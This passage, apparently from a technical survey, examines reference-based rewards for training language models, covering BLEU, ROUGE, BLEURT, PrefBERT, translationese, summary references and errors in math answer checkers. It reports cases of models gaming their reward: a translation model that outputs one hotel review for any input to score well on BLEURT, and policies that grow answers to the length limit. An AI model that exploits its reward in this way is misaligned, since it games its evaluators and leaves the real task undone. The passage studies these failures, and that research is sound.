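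ROUGE also became less accurate as the summaries improved. It matched people's choices about 57% of the time on pairs from supervised models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on pairs from a model trained with human feedback. The learned reward models still matched people's choices 62% of the time on the better summaries. A metric's validity therefore depends on the outputs it judges, which change during training.

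When Stiennon and colleagues optimized increasingly hard against an early version of the learned reward, people's preference for the summaries first rose and then fell, while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less. Over-optimization is evidently not limited to rewards that use references or count words, although a better scorer seems to postpone it.

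The most dramatic failure involved BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a candidate translation with a reference. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models in the ordinary way, then trained them further to score well on one metric at a time. The model produced 12 candidates for each source sentence, and training shifted probability towards those with better scores.

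In English-to-German translation, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The model had learned to write a clumsy German hotel review praising the location and the staff, whatever the English sentence was about. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, it produced one version 689 times and another, which differed by a single capital letter, 386 times. Together they made up more than a third of its output. Comparing each output with a reference did not prevent high scores, since the review scores 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

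Yan and colleagues traced the review to the training data, which contained many similar hotel reviews. The translation model could therefore produce such sentences easily, and BLEURT rated them highly. Training on another neural metric, BARTScore, led a German-to-English model to output "Mallorca!" repeatedly. The failures were hard to predict. BLEURT caused no such collapse in any of the three directions into English, and COMET caused none at all. In English-to-German translation, training on COMET raised the COMET score by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%. The lower BLEU score may only reflect different but equally good wording.

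The team found two ways to stop the collapse with BLEURT. They either added the ordinary training objective, which rewards predicting the reference word for word, or combined BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET. With either combined metric, the outputs became as varied as the reference translations. Most of the evidence for recovery comes from other metrics, however, and the researchers acknowledge that these metrics would not reveal a weakness they all share.

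### BLEU as a reward for language models

BLEU is a crude metric, but a single text can't match the words of thousands of different references. A universal translation like the ones that scored well under BLEURT would score almost zero under BLEU. That makes BLEU's return as a reward in May 2025 less surprising.

Chang and colleagues first tested how often BLEU favors the response people prefer, using about 900 pairs of chatbot responses. With one reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU matched people's choices more than 72% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter reward model matched them 76.7% of the time, and always choosing the longer response matched them 65.1% of the time.

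They then trained three models on the 5,000 prompts, from a pool of 50,000, for which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Most of the pool was writing tasks. The figures below are averages over four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. *Fine-tuning* here means supervised training to reproduce the references.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
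| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU clearly carries useful information, since random rewards did little or made the model worse. Training with BLEU came within 1.3 points of training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model and did slightly better on Llama. BLEU also beat one pass of fine-tuning on both Qwen models, but fine-tuning with the same number of updates did better on both. Chang and colleagues argue that no strictly fair comparison exists, because the two methods work so differently.

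They also looked for signs that the policy was exploiting BLEU. Two team members compared 120 pairs of responses from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which model had written which. One found the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. Because these figures include ties, they support rough equality at most. An automatic check of factual claims put the BLEU version ahead on two of three question sets and level on the third. The BLEU version started 27% of its responses with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so matching the references can't explain this.

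Jiang and colleagues judged BLEU much less favourably in January 2026, when they used it as a baseline for RLVRR, the method that checks for keywords and layout. They gave every method the same 10,000 prompts and averaged three runs. Their results for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B include the following.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | FollowBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
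| None | 2.1 | 8.9 | 24.7 | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 19.9 | 44.1 | 39.5 | 46.8 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 30.0 | 53.2 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 36.3 |
| GRPO, reward model | 32.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 | 49.0 | 37.3 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 33.6 | 54.9 | 47.8 | 54.6 | 39.8 |

Training with BLEU as the reward raised the base model's average score by 20 points, while a random reward raised it by one. The BLEU-trained model scored lower than the fine-tuned model, almost entirely because of AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares the answer with another model's. It nearly matched the fine-tuned model on IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether an answer obeys explicit instructions. The average also includes a fifth benchmark, MT-Bench, which has little effect because it is scored out of 10 and the others out of 100.

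### Why the two BLEU results differ

Both teams trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and tested on the first version of Arena-Hard. On that benchmark, BLEU trails the reward model by 0.5 points in Chang and colleagues' experiment and by 9.4 points in Jiang and colleagues'. The judge and the choice of benchmarks therefore can't explain the whole disagreement, and much of it must come from the training.

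Prompt selection is one likely cause. Jiang and colleagues drew their prompts at random, after removing those whose references failed their keyword and style checks. Chang and colleagues picked the prompts with the lowest BLEU scores. In their tests, training on the 1,000 hardest prompts gave an average of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for 1,000 random prompts and 33.4 for the 1,000 easiest, which was slightly below the untrained model. Selecting hard prompts seems to matter much less when training with a reward model. When they retrained the larger Qwen model on the prompts that were hardest according to its reward model, the average hardly changed.

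The references also came from different writers. GPT-4o-mini wrote all of Jiang and colleagues' references, while people wrote 45% of those in Chang and colleagues' pool and various language models wrote the rest. Chang and colleagues also compared references from several writers on the same 1,000 hard prompts. Training on the original mixture gave a score of 45.3, Claude's references gave 42.4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's gave only 34.6, which is no real improvement on the untrained model. Gemini was one of the strongest models they used, so a stronger writer doesn't necessarily supply better references. Gemini's low score may be due to length. Its references averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512, so the policy would often have incurred the brevity penalty whatever it wrote.

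The later experiment also compared BLEU with stronger alternatives. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned for three passes, rather than the one used in Chang and colleagues' main comparison. They also used a newer reward model, which topped a leading ranking in September 2025.

Both teams started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, so the starting model can't explain the gap there, though it does matter elsewhere. Chang and colleagues deliberately avoided models that had already been through instruction training. Jiang and colleagues included one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the BLEU reward lowered its average from 40.9 to 39.4, with the largest drop on IFEval, from 76.8 to 69.2. When a model already follows instructions well, training it to match a reference's wording can improve it less and harm it more.

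Neither team varied these conditions together, for instance by using BLEU on only the hardest of Jiang and colleagues' prompts, so we don't know how much each one contributed. But the two papers agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, BLEU greatly improves a base Qwen model, and thorough fine-tuning on the same references does at least as well. The main reason to use reinforcement learning with BLEU would then have to be something other than a higher score, such as the slightly better factual accuracy that Chang and colleagues measured.

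### What RLVRR adds, and whether it narrows the answers

RLVRR beat fine-tuning on the same references, and even fine-tuning on ten times as many, which averaged 38.5 on the 7-billion-parameter model. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to memorization during fine-tuning. They measured how close each model's outputs were in meaning to the references, on a scale where 1 is identical. On training prompts, the fine-tuned model scored 0.85 and the RLVRR model 0.84. On prompts that neither model had seen, the RLVRR model scored 0.78 and the fine-tuned model 0.76. The differences are small, but they are in the direction the explanation predicts.

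In tests on the 3-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 31.1. Removing the style reward lowered the average to 28.3, and removing the keyword reward lowered it to 18.1. Choosing keywords at random, after removing common function words, still gave 27.0, compared with 23.8 for BLEU and 26.7 for fine-tuning. The random version kept the style reward, which may explain some of its advantage over BLEU, but the result suggests that BLEU does worse partly because it gives credit for matching unimportant words.

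The number of references made little difference. RLVRR normally uses three and takes the best match for each key point. With only one, the average fell from 31.1 to 30.7, which is a weak reason to use three.

Jiang and colleagues found no loss of variety in wording with RLVRR, although rewarding a reference's keywords in order might be expected to make the policy's answers more alike. They sampled five answers to each prompt and measured *Self-BLEU*, which scores each answer against the others from the same model, so a lower score means more variety. RLVRR scored 24.0, the reward model 23.9 and the official instruction-trained model 23.7. Self-BLEU doesn't measure variety in substance, so five answers that make the same points in different words would score well.

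Chang and colleagues have some evidence on this from creative writing tasks, where many different answers are valid. Their BLEU-trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7, close to the 67.2 of the version trained with a reward model and well above the 60.4 of the version given one pass of fine-tuning. Rewarding overlap with a single reference doesn't seem to have made the model noticeably worse at creative writing, at least by the judge's scores.

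### A small learned metric as the reward

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, June 2025) reports a better result from training on a learned metric than BLEURT's collapse. Its metric, PrefBERT, is a network of only 150 million parameters. It reads a reference and a candidate and predicts a quality rating, which it learned to do from about 19,000 rated answers.

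The team used GRPO to train instruction-tuned Qwen models on questions from Reddit and two collections of general instructions. They compared PrefBERT with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a 3-billion-parameter reward model that sees no reference. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. The results for the 3-billion-parameter policy were as follows:

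| Training | GPT-4's average rating | Answers people rated 4 or 5 | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 37.8% | 194 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.59 | 13.4% | 146 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 41.7% | 182 |
| GRPO, BERTScore | 3.49 | 41.5% | 180 |
| GRPO, PrefBERT | 3.98 | 51.0% | 258 |
| GRPO, reward model | 3.99 | 31.7% | 710 |

PrefBERT did best when people were the judges and practically tied for first when GPT-4 was. The size of its lead is uncertain because the paper gives an average of 51%, which doesn't match its figures of 60%, 55% and 55% for the three collections, but PrefBERT is ahead with either figure.

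Fine-tuning on the references made the model much worse, which the team partly attributes to casual and sometimes incorrect Reddit answers. Training with PrefBERT used the same references and improved the model, so the damage from poor references depends heavily on how the reward uses them.

Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L and BERTScore achieved little because their rewards hardly changed during training, which could mean that the signal was too weak. A narrow range of scores can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which stretches any range to the same width. But this stretches the errors along with the real differences. If ROUGE-L gives four answers nearly identical scores, incidental differences in wording can determine which one the update reinforces.

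The reward model without a reference failed differently, because its reward rose with length. By step 60 the policy was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 gave these answers the highest average score of any trained policy, but people rated them worse than the untrained model's. A team using only the automatic judge would have chosen a reward that made its model worse. The BLEU and RLVRR tables are open to the same doubt because they rely mainly on GPT-4.1-mini, although AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length and Chang and colleagues added a small human comparison.

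## Valid translations and summaries that score low because they differ from the reference

The complaint that these rewards punish valid alternatives rests on a short argument:

1. An input has many valid outputs.
2. The reference is one of them.
3. A candidate's score falls as it moves away from the reference.
4. Some valid outputs therefore score lower than worse outputs that happen to be closer to the reference.

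Hardly anyone disputes that a text can have many valid translations and summaries. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, give an example in which even the meaning is ambiguous: "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal could be Ravi's or Mohan's. If the target language forces a choice, a candidate that chooses differently from the reference is just as faithful to the English. References can also contain factual errors, but the argument holds even if every reference is perfect.

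BLEU's formula guarantees that the score falls as the wording moves further from the reference, while a learned metric could give two differently worded texts the same score. A lower score causes harm when a worse candidate is closer to the reference than a better one, as with the wrong weekday in the minister example. A drop in score that all the candidates share has no effect under GRPO.

### Random misses and a systematic preference

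Like other reward errors, a mismatch in wording matters most when it recurs. A reference translator's choice between two synonyms may lower a candidate's reward on one sentence and raise it on the next. But if reference translators nearly always keep the word order of the source, candidates that rearrange sentences to read better lose reward on almost every prompt.

In an invented example, a policy writes two translations of each sentence, one literal and one freer, and the freer one is always better by 2 points. Accidents of wording add a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points to the difference between their scores. The freer translation still scores higher about 58% of the time, so training slowly moves the policy towards it. If the freer translation also loses 4 points every time because its style differs from the reference's, it scores higher only about 42% of the time, and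 training moves the policy towards the worse style at the same pace. A consistent penalty can therefore reverse the direction of training even when it is less than half the standard deviation of the random error.

The charge is therefore much more serious if references share a style. In translation, there is good evidence that they do.

### The experiment with paraphrased references

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, changed the references while keeping the metrics the same. They used the WMT 2019 English-to-German news test, which has 1,997 sentences and submissions from 22 systems. Ten professional linguists wrote a second reference translation of every sentence. Other linguists then paraphrased both the official reference and the new one.

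In a trial on 100 sentences, the linguists made only minor changes and the metric scores hardly moved. The team then told them to paraphrase "as much as possible" by reading the sentence several times, noting its key concepts, writing their own version without looking at the original, and reworking any phrases that were still too similar. The team also suggested using synonyms, a different sentence structure and a different starting point. For the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle", the official German reference follows the English order, while one paraphrase begins with the problems in Harlem's churches, which silence the bells.

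Replacing the official reference with a paraphrase of it lowered BLEU scores, from around 45 to around 15 for the best systems, but improved the ranking of systems. The Kendall correlation between BLEU and WMT's human ratings rose from 0.72 to 0.79. Leaving ties aside, this means that BLEU put about eight more of the 231 pairs among the 22 systems in the right order. Some of those pairs were at the top of the ranking, where a developer most needs the order to be right. Among the seven systems that people rated highest, BLEU ranked the best one, from Facebook, sixth with the official reference and first with the paraphrase.

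Paraphrasing may not explain all of the rise. The second ordinary reference already gave a correlation of 0.76, and paraphrasing it raised that only to 0.77. On the 2018 test set, however, paraphrasing the official reference raised the correlation from 0.75 to 0.91.

A test with only three systems gives clearer evidence of a bias in style. The baseline learned from human-translated pairs of English and German sentences. The second system added *automatic post-editing*, in which another model rewrites the output to make it more natural. The third used *back-translation*, in which a program translates ordinary German text into English to create extra training pairs with natural German on the output side.

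| | Baseline | Post-editing | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's rating, 0 to 100 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, official reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

People rated back-translation best and the baseline worst. BLEU ranked the baseline first when it used the official reference, but it matched the human ranking when it used the paraphrased reference. The raters judged how well each translation expressed the meaning of the English, so the two more natural systems did not win on style alone.

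Scored against the paraphrase, the best and worst systems differ by only 0.4 points, which would be weak evidence by itself. But the team also built a reference from the higher-rated of the two paraphrases for each sentence, and it ranked the systems in the same order. A reference built the same way from the two ordinary translations still put the baseline first, by 0.1 points, so choosing better ordinary translations reduced the error but didn't remove it.

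### Translationese

Freitag and colleagues attribute these results to *translationese*, the traces that a source language leaves in a translation. Translators tend to work phrase by phrase, keeping the order of the original sentence and choosing words that mirror it. They often simplify it too. An accurate translation can therefore read differently from a text originally written in German.

The team measured this by matching the words of each German reference to their English counterparts and calculating the distance between their positions. Paraphrasing moved the references further from the English word order, raising the average distance from 5.17 to 6.43 for the official reference and from 5.27 to 6.88 for the second one.

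The paraphrased references also changed which matches earned BLEU points. When the team scored Facebook's system against the official reference, the four-token sequence that matched most often was the German for ", he said.", with 28 matches. A translation gets this match by putting the phrase where the English has it. With the paraphrases, the most frequent matches included names and facts that a good translation should contain in any style, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake", which matched three times each.

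This also explains why more accurate references weren't always better for scoring. A literal reference can be perfectly accurate and still raise the scores of other literal translations. Raters gave the official reference 85.3 out of 100 for accuracy and its paraphrase 81.8. The team then built a reference from the best-rated of all four versions of each sentence, which averaged 95.3. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.79 with this reference, no higher than with the 81.8-point paraphrase, and in the three-system test BLEU wrongly ranked post-editing below the baseline. Giving BLEU several references didn't solve the problem either.

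The accuracy ratings may themselves favour literal translations. The researchers suspect that raters mark down translations whose structure departs from the source because they find them harder to check. Accuracy did seem to help YiSi-1, a metric that compares meaning. Its correlation was 0.84 with the paraphrase of the official reference and 0.86 with the better-rated of the two paraphrases.

*Lost in Literalism* (2025), a study of translationese in language models, used reference-free scores to avoid a bias towards translationese in the test set's references. Removing the references may not be enough, because a judge can prefer literal style without them. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) found a bias towards translationese in GPT-4o's judgements across languages, and it was stronger for languages with fewer resources.

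### Why good summaries differ more than good translations

Two good translations of a sentence should at least have the same content, but two good summaries of an article can cover different points. In a standard collection of CNN articles, the average article has about 760 words and the average reference summary has 46. The summary's writer has to leave out almost everything, and what to keep depends on what the reader wants to know.

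*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) shows two summaries of an article about US mortgages. Both mention the difficulty for buyers. One gives the average rate, 5.09%, and reports a third week of declines. The other omits the figure and explains that the Federal Reserve has been raising interest rates and will probably continue. If the reference included the figure but not the Federal Reserve, the second summary would lose points even though its choice of details was reasonable.

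The team compared three systems on 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022. BRIO was trained to imitate the reference summaries in standard datasets. T0 followed written instructions, but its training included some of the same datasets. GPT-3 was only told to summarize each article in three sentences, or in one for the BBC. Three people read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst, using their own idea of a good summary. The team also calculated ROUGE-L on 500 older articles from each dataset.

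| | GPT-3 | BRIO | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN: majority chose it as best | 58% | 36% | 8% |
| CNN: ROUGE-L | 24.7 | 31.4 | 28.5 |
| BBC: majority chose it as best | 57% | 20% | 30% |
| BBC: ROUGE-L | 20.6 | 41.0 | 35.8 |

On the BBC articles, ROUGE-L ranked the systems in almost the reverse of the readers' order. BRIO scored twice as high as GPT-3, although readers chose BRIO as the worst system for 56% of articles. BERTScore also ranked GPT-3 last on both datasets, so the problem extends beyond exact word matching.

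However, GPT-3 may have lost points partly because its summaries were valid alternatives and partly because the references were poor summaries, and these results don't show how much each contributed. The BBC dataset's creators removed the first sentence of each article and treated it as a summary of the rest, though it was never meant as one. The CNN references are bullet points that appeared beside the articles.

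Training on a dataset's references also seems to have raised ROUGE scores. T0 scored higher than GPT-3 on the three datasets in the study that it had been trained on. On the fourth, Newsroom, T0's ROUGE-L was 21.4 and GPT-3's was 22.2.

The readers also disagreed with one another. All three agreed that GPT-3 was best for fewer than 30% of articles. For more than 60% of articles, at least one reader chose the runner-up (BRIO for CNN, T0 for the BBC). Length may explain some of the preference for GPT-3, since its sentences were longer and *DecipherPref* (2023) found that people tend to favour longer news summaries. Any single reference is only one of several choices that different readers would make.

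The choices that matter for training are those that recur across references. Whether a reference mentions the Federal Reserve is largely specific to one article. But the CNN references consistently draw on the beginning of the article, copy its wording and include many specific details, and BRIO's summaries do the same. A policy trained on ROUGE against these references would probably learn to do this too, whether or not readers wanted it.

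References can still influence a metric that doesn't use them at scoring time. Goyal and colleagues also tested metrics that compare a summary only with the article, and none matched the readers' ranking on both datasets. Two of these metrics had been trained with reference summaries as examples of good ones.

### Descriptions of videos and charts

The same problem appears outside translation and summarization. An *audio description* is a spoken narration for blind and low-vision viewers that fits into the silences in a video. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026) had professionals describe 433 YouTube videos averaging five minutes. Each script has about 19 short descriptions, so the writers had to leave out much of what was visible.

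The researchers had a language-model judge compare other models' scripts with the professional ones and rate four qualities from 1 to 5. The models' average accuracy scores were between 1.16 and 1.63, far below their scores for the other three qualities. The researchers think this is partly because the judge penalized scripts for including correct details that the professionals left out.

They then compared the judge's ratings with those of seven blind and low-vision listeners, who each rated four videos. On accuracy, the correlation was −0.264 when the judge used the professional script and +0.244 when it used the video and its transcript. With only 28 ratings, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Replacing the script also gave the judge the video, so the comparison changes two things at once. The researchers point out that people who can't see the video have to judge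 accuracy by whether the narration sounds plausible. The change of sign is therefore only weak evidence that scoring against a reference penalizes valid descriptions that differ from it. On how descriptive the narration was, the correlation rose from 0.340 to 0.583, and the higher figure is statistically significant.

In *LEXARA-RF*, Palani and Setlur (2026) counted valid alternatives more directly. They took 120 answers to questions about data, each a chart with an explanation, and scored them with and without references. The two scores differed substantially in 36 cases. Two people examined these cases and classified 44% as valid alternatives, 32% as differences in phrasing and 24% as real errors.

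In about three-quarters of the large disagreements, therefore, there was nothing wrong with the answer. Even so, the team found no significant difference on 11 of 13 measures in how well reference-based and reference-free scores agreed with experts. Their reference-based scores compared specific features, such as which data fields and filters the chart used. Plain text similarity did much worse. Its correlation with expert ratings was 0.18 for BLEU, 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.46 for BERTScore, against a median of about 0.60 for the reference-free measures. Scoring against a reference can misjudge some valid answers and still be about as useful as scoring without one, if the comparison is well designed.

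### How much rewording learned metrics and judges tolerate

Defenders of references can reply that most of this evidence concerns metrics that count matching words, and that newer metrics recognize a paraphrase. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) report data in *REBEAL* that support this reply. In one test, they kept the candidate translation and replaced the reference with a translation into a third language, which had the right meaning but shared hardly any words with the candidate. In another, they replaced the reference with a neighbouring sentence from the same document, which was in the right language but had the wrong meaning. The table gives the average fall in score. Each metric has its own scale, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

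| | Right meaning, wrong language | Wrong meaning, right language |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 40.0 | 26.9 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.176 | 0.463 |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 0.783 | 7.11 |

Changing the meaning lowered the two learned metrics' scores more than changing the words did, nine times as much for MetricX. The reverse was true of chrF, a surface metric. The researchers count this tolerance of foreign-language references as a weakness, and it is one when a reference is in the wrong language by mistake. But it also shows that the metric can match meaning across very different words.

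Learned metrics still depend heavily on the reference. Gain and colleagues took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated one. For German into English, COMET's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.85 with the wrong source and to 0.43 with the wrong reference. Across the languages they tested, the wrong reference lowered the score more in 99.54% of cases. This suggests that when a source is ambiguous and the reference translates it as Ravi's proposal, COMET may score a translation about Mohan's too low. The experiment doesn't show that COMET penalizes paraphrases, because the wrong references were unrelated sentences.

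Results on actual rewording are less reassuring than the test with foreign-language references. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) had a language model rephrase medical answers six times and scored each version. The scores of a language-model judge varied most, followed by BLEURT and BERTScore, while BLEU and ROUGE were fairly stable. The researchers suggest that medical terms survived the rewording and kept the overlap high, and that the judge was sensitive to punctuation and formatting. A scorer that can recognize a paraphrase may therefore still score it differently because of its formatting.

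Idioms, slang and poetry are a harder test, because a good translation often can't be literal. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Mapping*, collected 7,530 human scores for such translations between Chinese and English. They summarize each metric's agreement with people as an average of several accuracies and correlations, on a scale with a maximum of 100:

| | Uses a reference | Agreement with people |
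|---|---|---|
| BLEU | yes | 64.9 |
| COMET | yes | 69.0 |
| MetricX-24 | yes | 56.2 |
| MetricX-24, source-only version | no | 41.7 |
| GEMBA-DA, a language-model judge | no | 77.2 |

MetricX did considerably better here with a reference, probably because the reference showed what the idiom meant. The best result came from a judge without a reference, but Lavie and colleagues reported that in WMT's 2025 campaign, the baseline metrics that used references beat language models at judging individual segments. Using a reference can lower the scores of some valid translations and still make scores more accurate on average.

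*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that language-model judges of factual question answering often fail to follow the reference when it conflicts with what they learned in training. This could protect a valid answer that the reference's writer didn't think of, but it could also lead a judge that learned something false to reject a correct reference.

A metric that gave literal and natural translations equal scores would no longer push a policy towards translationese, but it wouldn't reward better prose either. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) argues that WMT's way of grading metrics gives more weight to preserving meaning than to fluency, and that metric developers inherit this preference. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), 15 keen readers compared published translations of novels with machine translations. They preferred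 the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages, but every automatic metric and language-model judge in the study favoured the machine version.

### What a policy learns from these scores

Developers still train on surface overlap with the reference. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) used GRPO to train a legal translation model, with the chrF score against the reference as the quality reward. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that combines an XCOMET score, a language-model judge's score and the share of key terms, such as technical vocabulary, that the candidate has in common with the reference. The team added the key-term score because XCOMET might miss errors in terminology. This score partly restores the penalty for synonyms, though in technical texts a developer may want the policy to use one fixed term.

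A reward's bias toward literal style affects GRPO only when the candidates for a prompt differ in style. If two of eight translations rearrange the sentence, those two score lower and become less likely. The effect weakens as the policy writes fewer of them, but by then it has mostly stopped producing the freer style. Its translations would become less varied, and its average score would not reveal this because it would be rising.

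The strength of this effect in practice is uncertain. Freitag and colleagues ranked finished systems and did not train any on their paraphrases. Ordinary supervised training also teaches a model to imitate its references' style, so avoiding reinforcement learning wouldn't prevent translationese.

Paraphrased references improved evaluation but may not suit training. The best systems scored only about 15 BLEU against them over the whole test set, so many single sentences would share few, if any, long word sequences with the reference. The eight candidates would then have nearly equal scores, and GRPO would magnify the small differences caused by accidental matches. A metric that compares meaning seems better than a reference that removes most of the overlap.

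Keeping candidates close to a reference can also reduce length bias. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found less of this bias in versions of MetricX-24 with access to a reference than in the version without one, plausibly because the reference indicates how long a good translation should be. Scoring against a reference penalizes some good long answers, but it would probably also reduce the reward for the runaway growth in length that Li and colleagues saw with a reference-free reward model.

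## Correct answers rejected by answer checkers and code tests

Scoring against a reference can cause errors in mathematics as well as in free translation. A mathematical answer is right or wrong whatever its style, but the same correct answer can be written in many ways, and a program has to recognize it. A correct answer that the checker rejects is a *false negative*, and a wrong answer that it accepts is a *false positive*.

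### What a rule-based checker misses

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured false negatives in Prime Verifier, a widely used answer checker that applies fixed rules. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters answered more than 250,000 problems four times each. About 226,000 of its answers were in the required format but failed the check. The team counted a rejected answer as correct only if two language models both judged that it matched the reference. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. The team reviewed 200 of them by hand and found one mistake.

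They sorted the causes into seven classes, with examples such as these:

| Cause | Reference | Equivalent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Form of the expression | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of the number | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | (1,2), (3,4) | {(1,2), (3,4)} |
| Choice of symbols | α, β | a, b |

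Differences in language were the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation. Most of the answers in the table are plainly right, but whether a few are correct depends on the question. For example, 85.71 only approximates 600/7, so a checker should reject it if the problem asks for an exact value. Accepting every close number would fix some false negatives but create false positives.

### Why 38.5% is not the false negative rate

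Of the answers the checker rejected, 38.5% were correct. This is easy to confuse with the false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. Xu and colleagues misstate the figure in their abstract, which presents 38% as a share of all the model's responses.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, 600 of them correct, and the checker has a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 5%.

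| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Wrong | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Correct answers make up 120 of the 500 rejections, or 24%. This share changes with the policy's accuracy even if the checker stays the same. If 900 of the responses were correct, the checker would reject 180 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, and the share would be 65%. If only 200 were correct, it would be 5%.

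The 38.5% is therefore high partly because the model was good at these problems. It wrote over a million responses. If the checker correctly accepted nearly all of those outside the 226,000, about 860,000 responses were correct and the checker rejected 87,000 of them, a false negative rate of about 10%. This estimate is rough because some responses may have lacked the required format, but it is consistent with the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, in which rule-based checkers rejected an average of 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics. On general science questions, where answers contain more words, they rejected 42% to 65%.

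The false negative rate, the share of correct answers that a checker rejects, can also be higher on the hard problems that developers prefer for training. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 difficult problems, an average of 20% of all the model's answers were correct but rejected by the checker. Because that 20% is a share of all answers, including wrong ones, the false negative rate must have been higher.

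Under GRPO, one false negative can waste a whole group. In the earlier example of four attempts at a sum, only 36 was correct. If the policy writes "36." and the checker can't handle the full stop, all four rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. In the training runs, the checker found no correct answer among the eight attempts for 50% of prompts, while the language models found none for only 35%. This waste was greatest early in training, when correct answers to hard problems are still rare.

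### How much depends on the checker's settings

In *Where the Verifier Fails* (September 2026), Xin tested checkers on altered reference answers instead of a model's answers. The alterations, such as an added full stop or line break, can't change an answer's meaning, so every rejection must be a false negative.

Math-Verify, a popular library, accepted 79.9% of the rewritten answers in its default configuration, which reads the mathematical typesetting language LaTeX, and 53.8% in its configuration for plain expressions. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle, so the two percentages don't cover exactly the same inputs. But when both configurations judged the same answers, they disagreed on 49.9%.

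Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under the LaTeX setting, and difficult mathematics played little part. These figures mean that two teams can use the same problems, references and library and still train on quite different rewards. They don't show how often a real policy would lose reward, since policies don't write all these variants equally often.

### What random errors do to the reward

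The simplest way to analyse a checker's effect on training is to assume that its errors are random. Every correct answer then has the same probability of rejection, FN, and every wrong answer has the same probability of acceptance, FP. Let r\* be the true reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer receives an average reward of FP, and a correct one receives 1 − FN. One formula covers both cases:

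expected reward = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × r\*

With the rates from the example, the average reward is 0.05 + 0.75 × r\*, so wrong answers average 0.05 and correct ones 0.80. The constant 0.05 drops out under GRPO. The difference between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.75, but correct answers still score higher on average, as they do whenever FP and FN add up to less than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if the sum exceeds 1, training favours wrong answers.

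The factor 1 − FP − FN is known as *Youden's index*, or J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 60% of answers are correct, the example checker gives a gap of 1.50, about 73% of the 2.04 from a perfect checker. If 95% are correct, the gap is 1.76, only 38% of the 4.59 from a perfect checker. When a policy is nearly always right, most of the differences in reward within a group come from the checker's mistakes.

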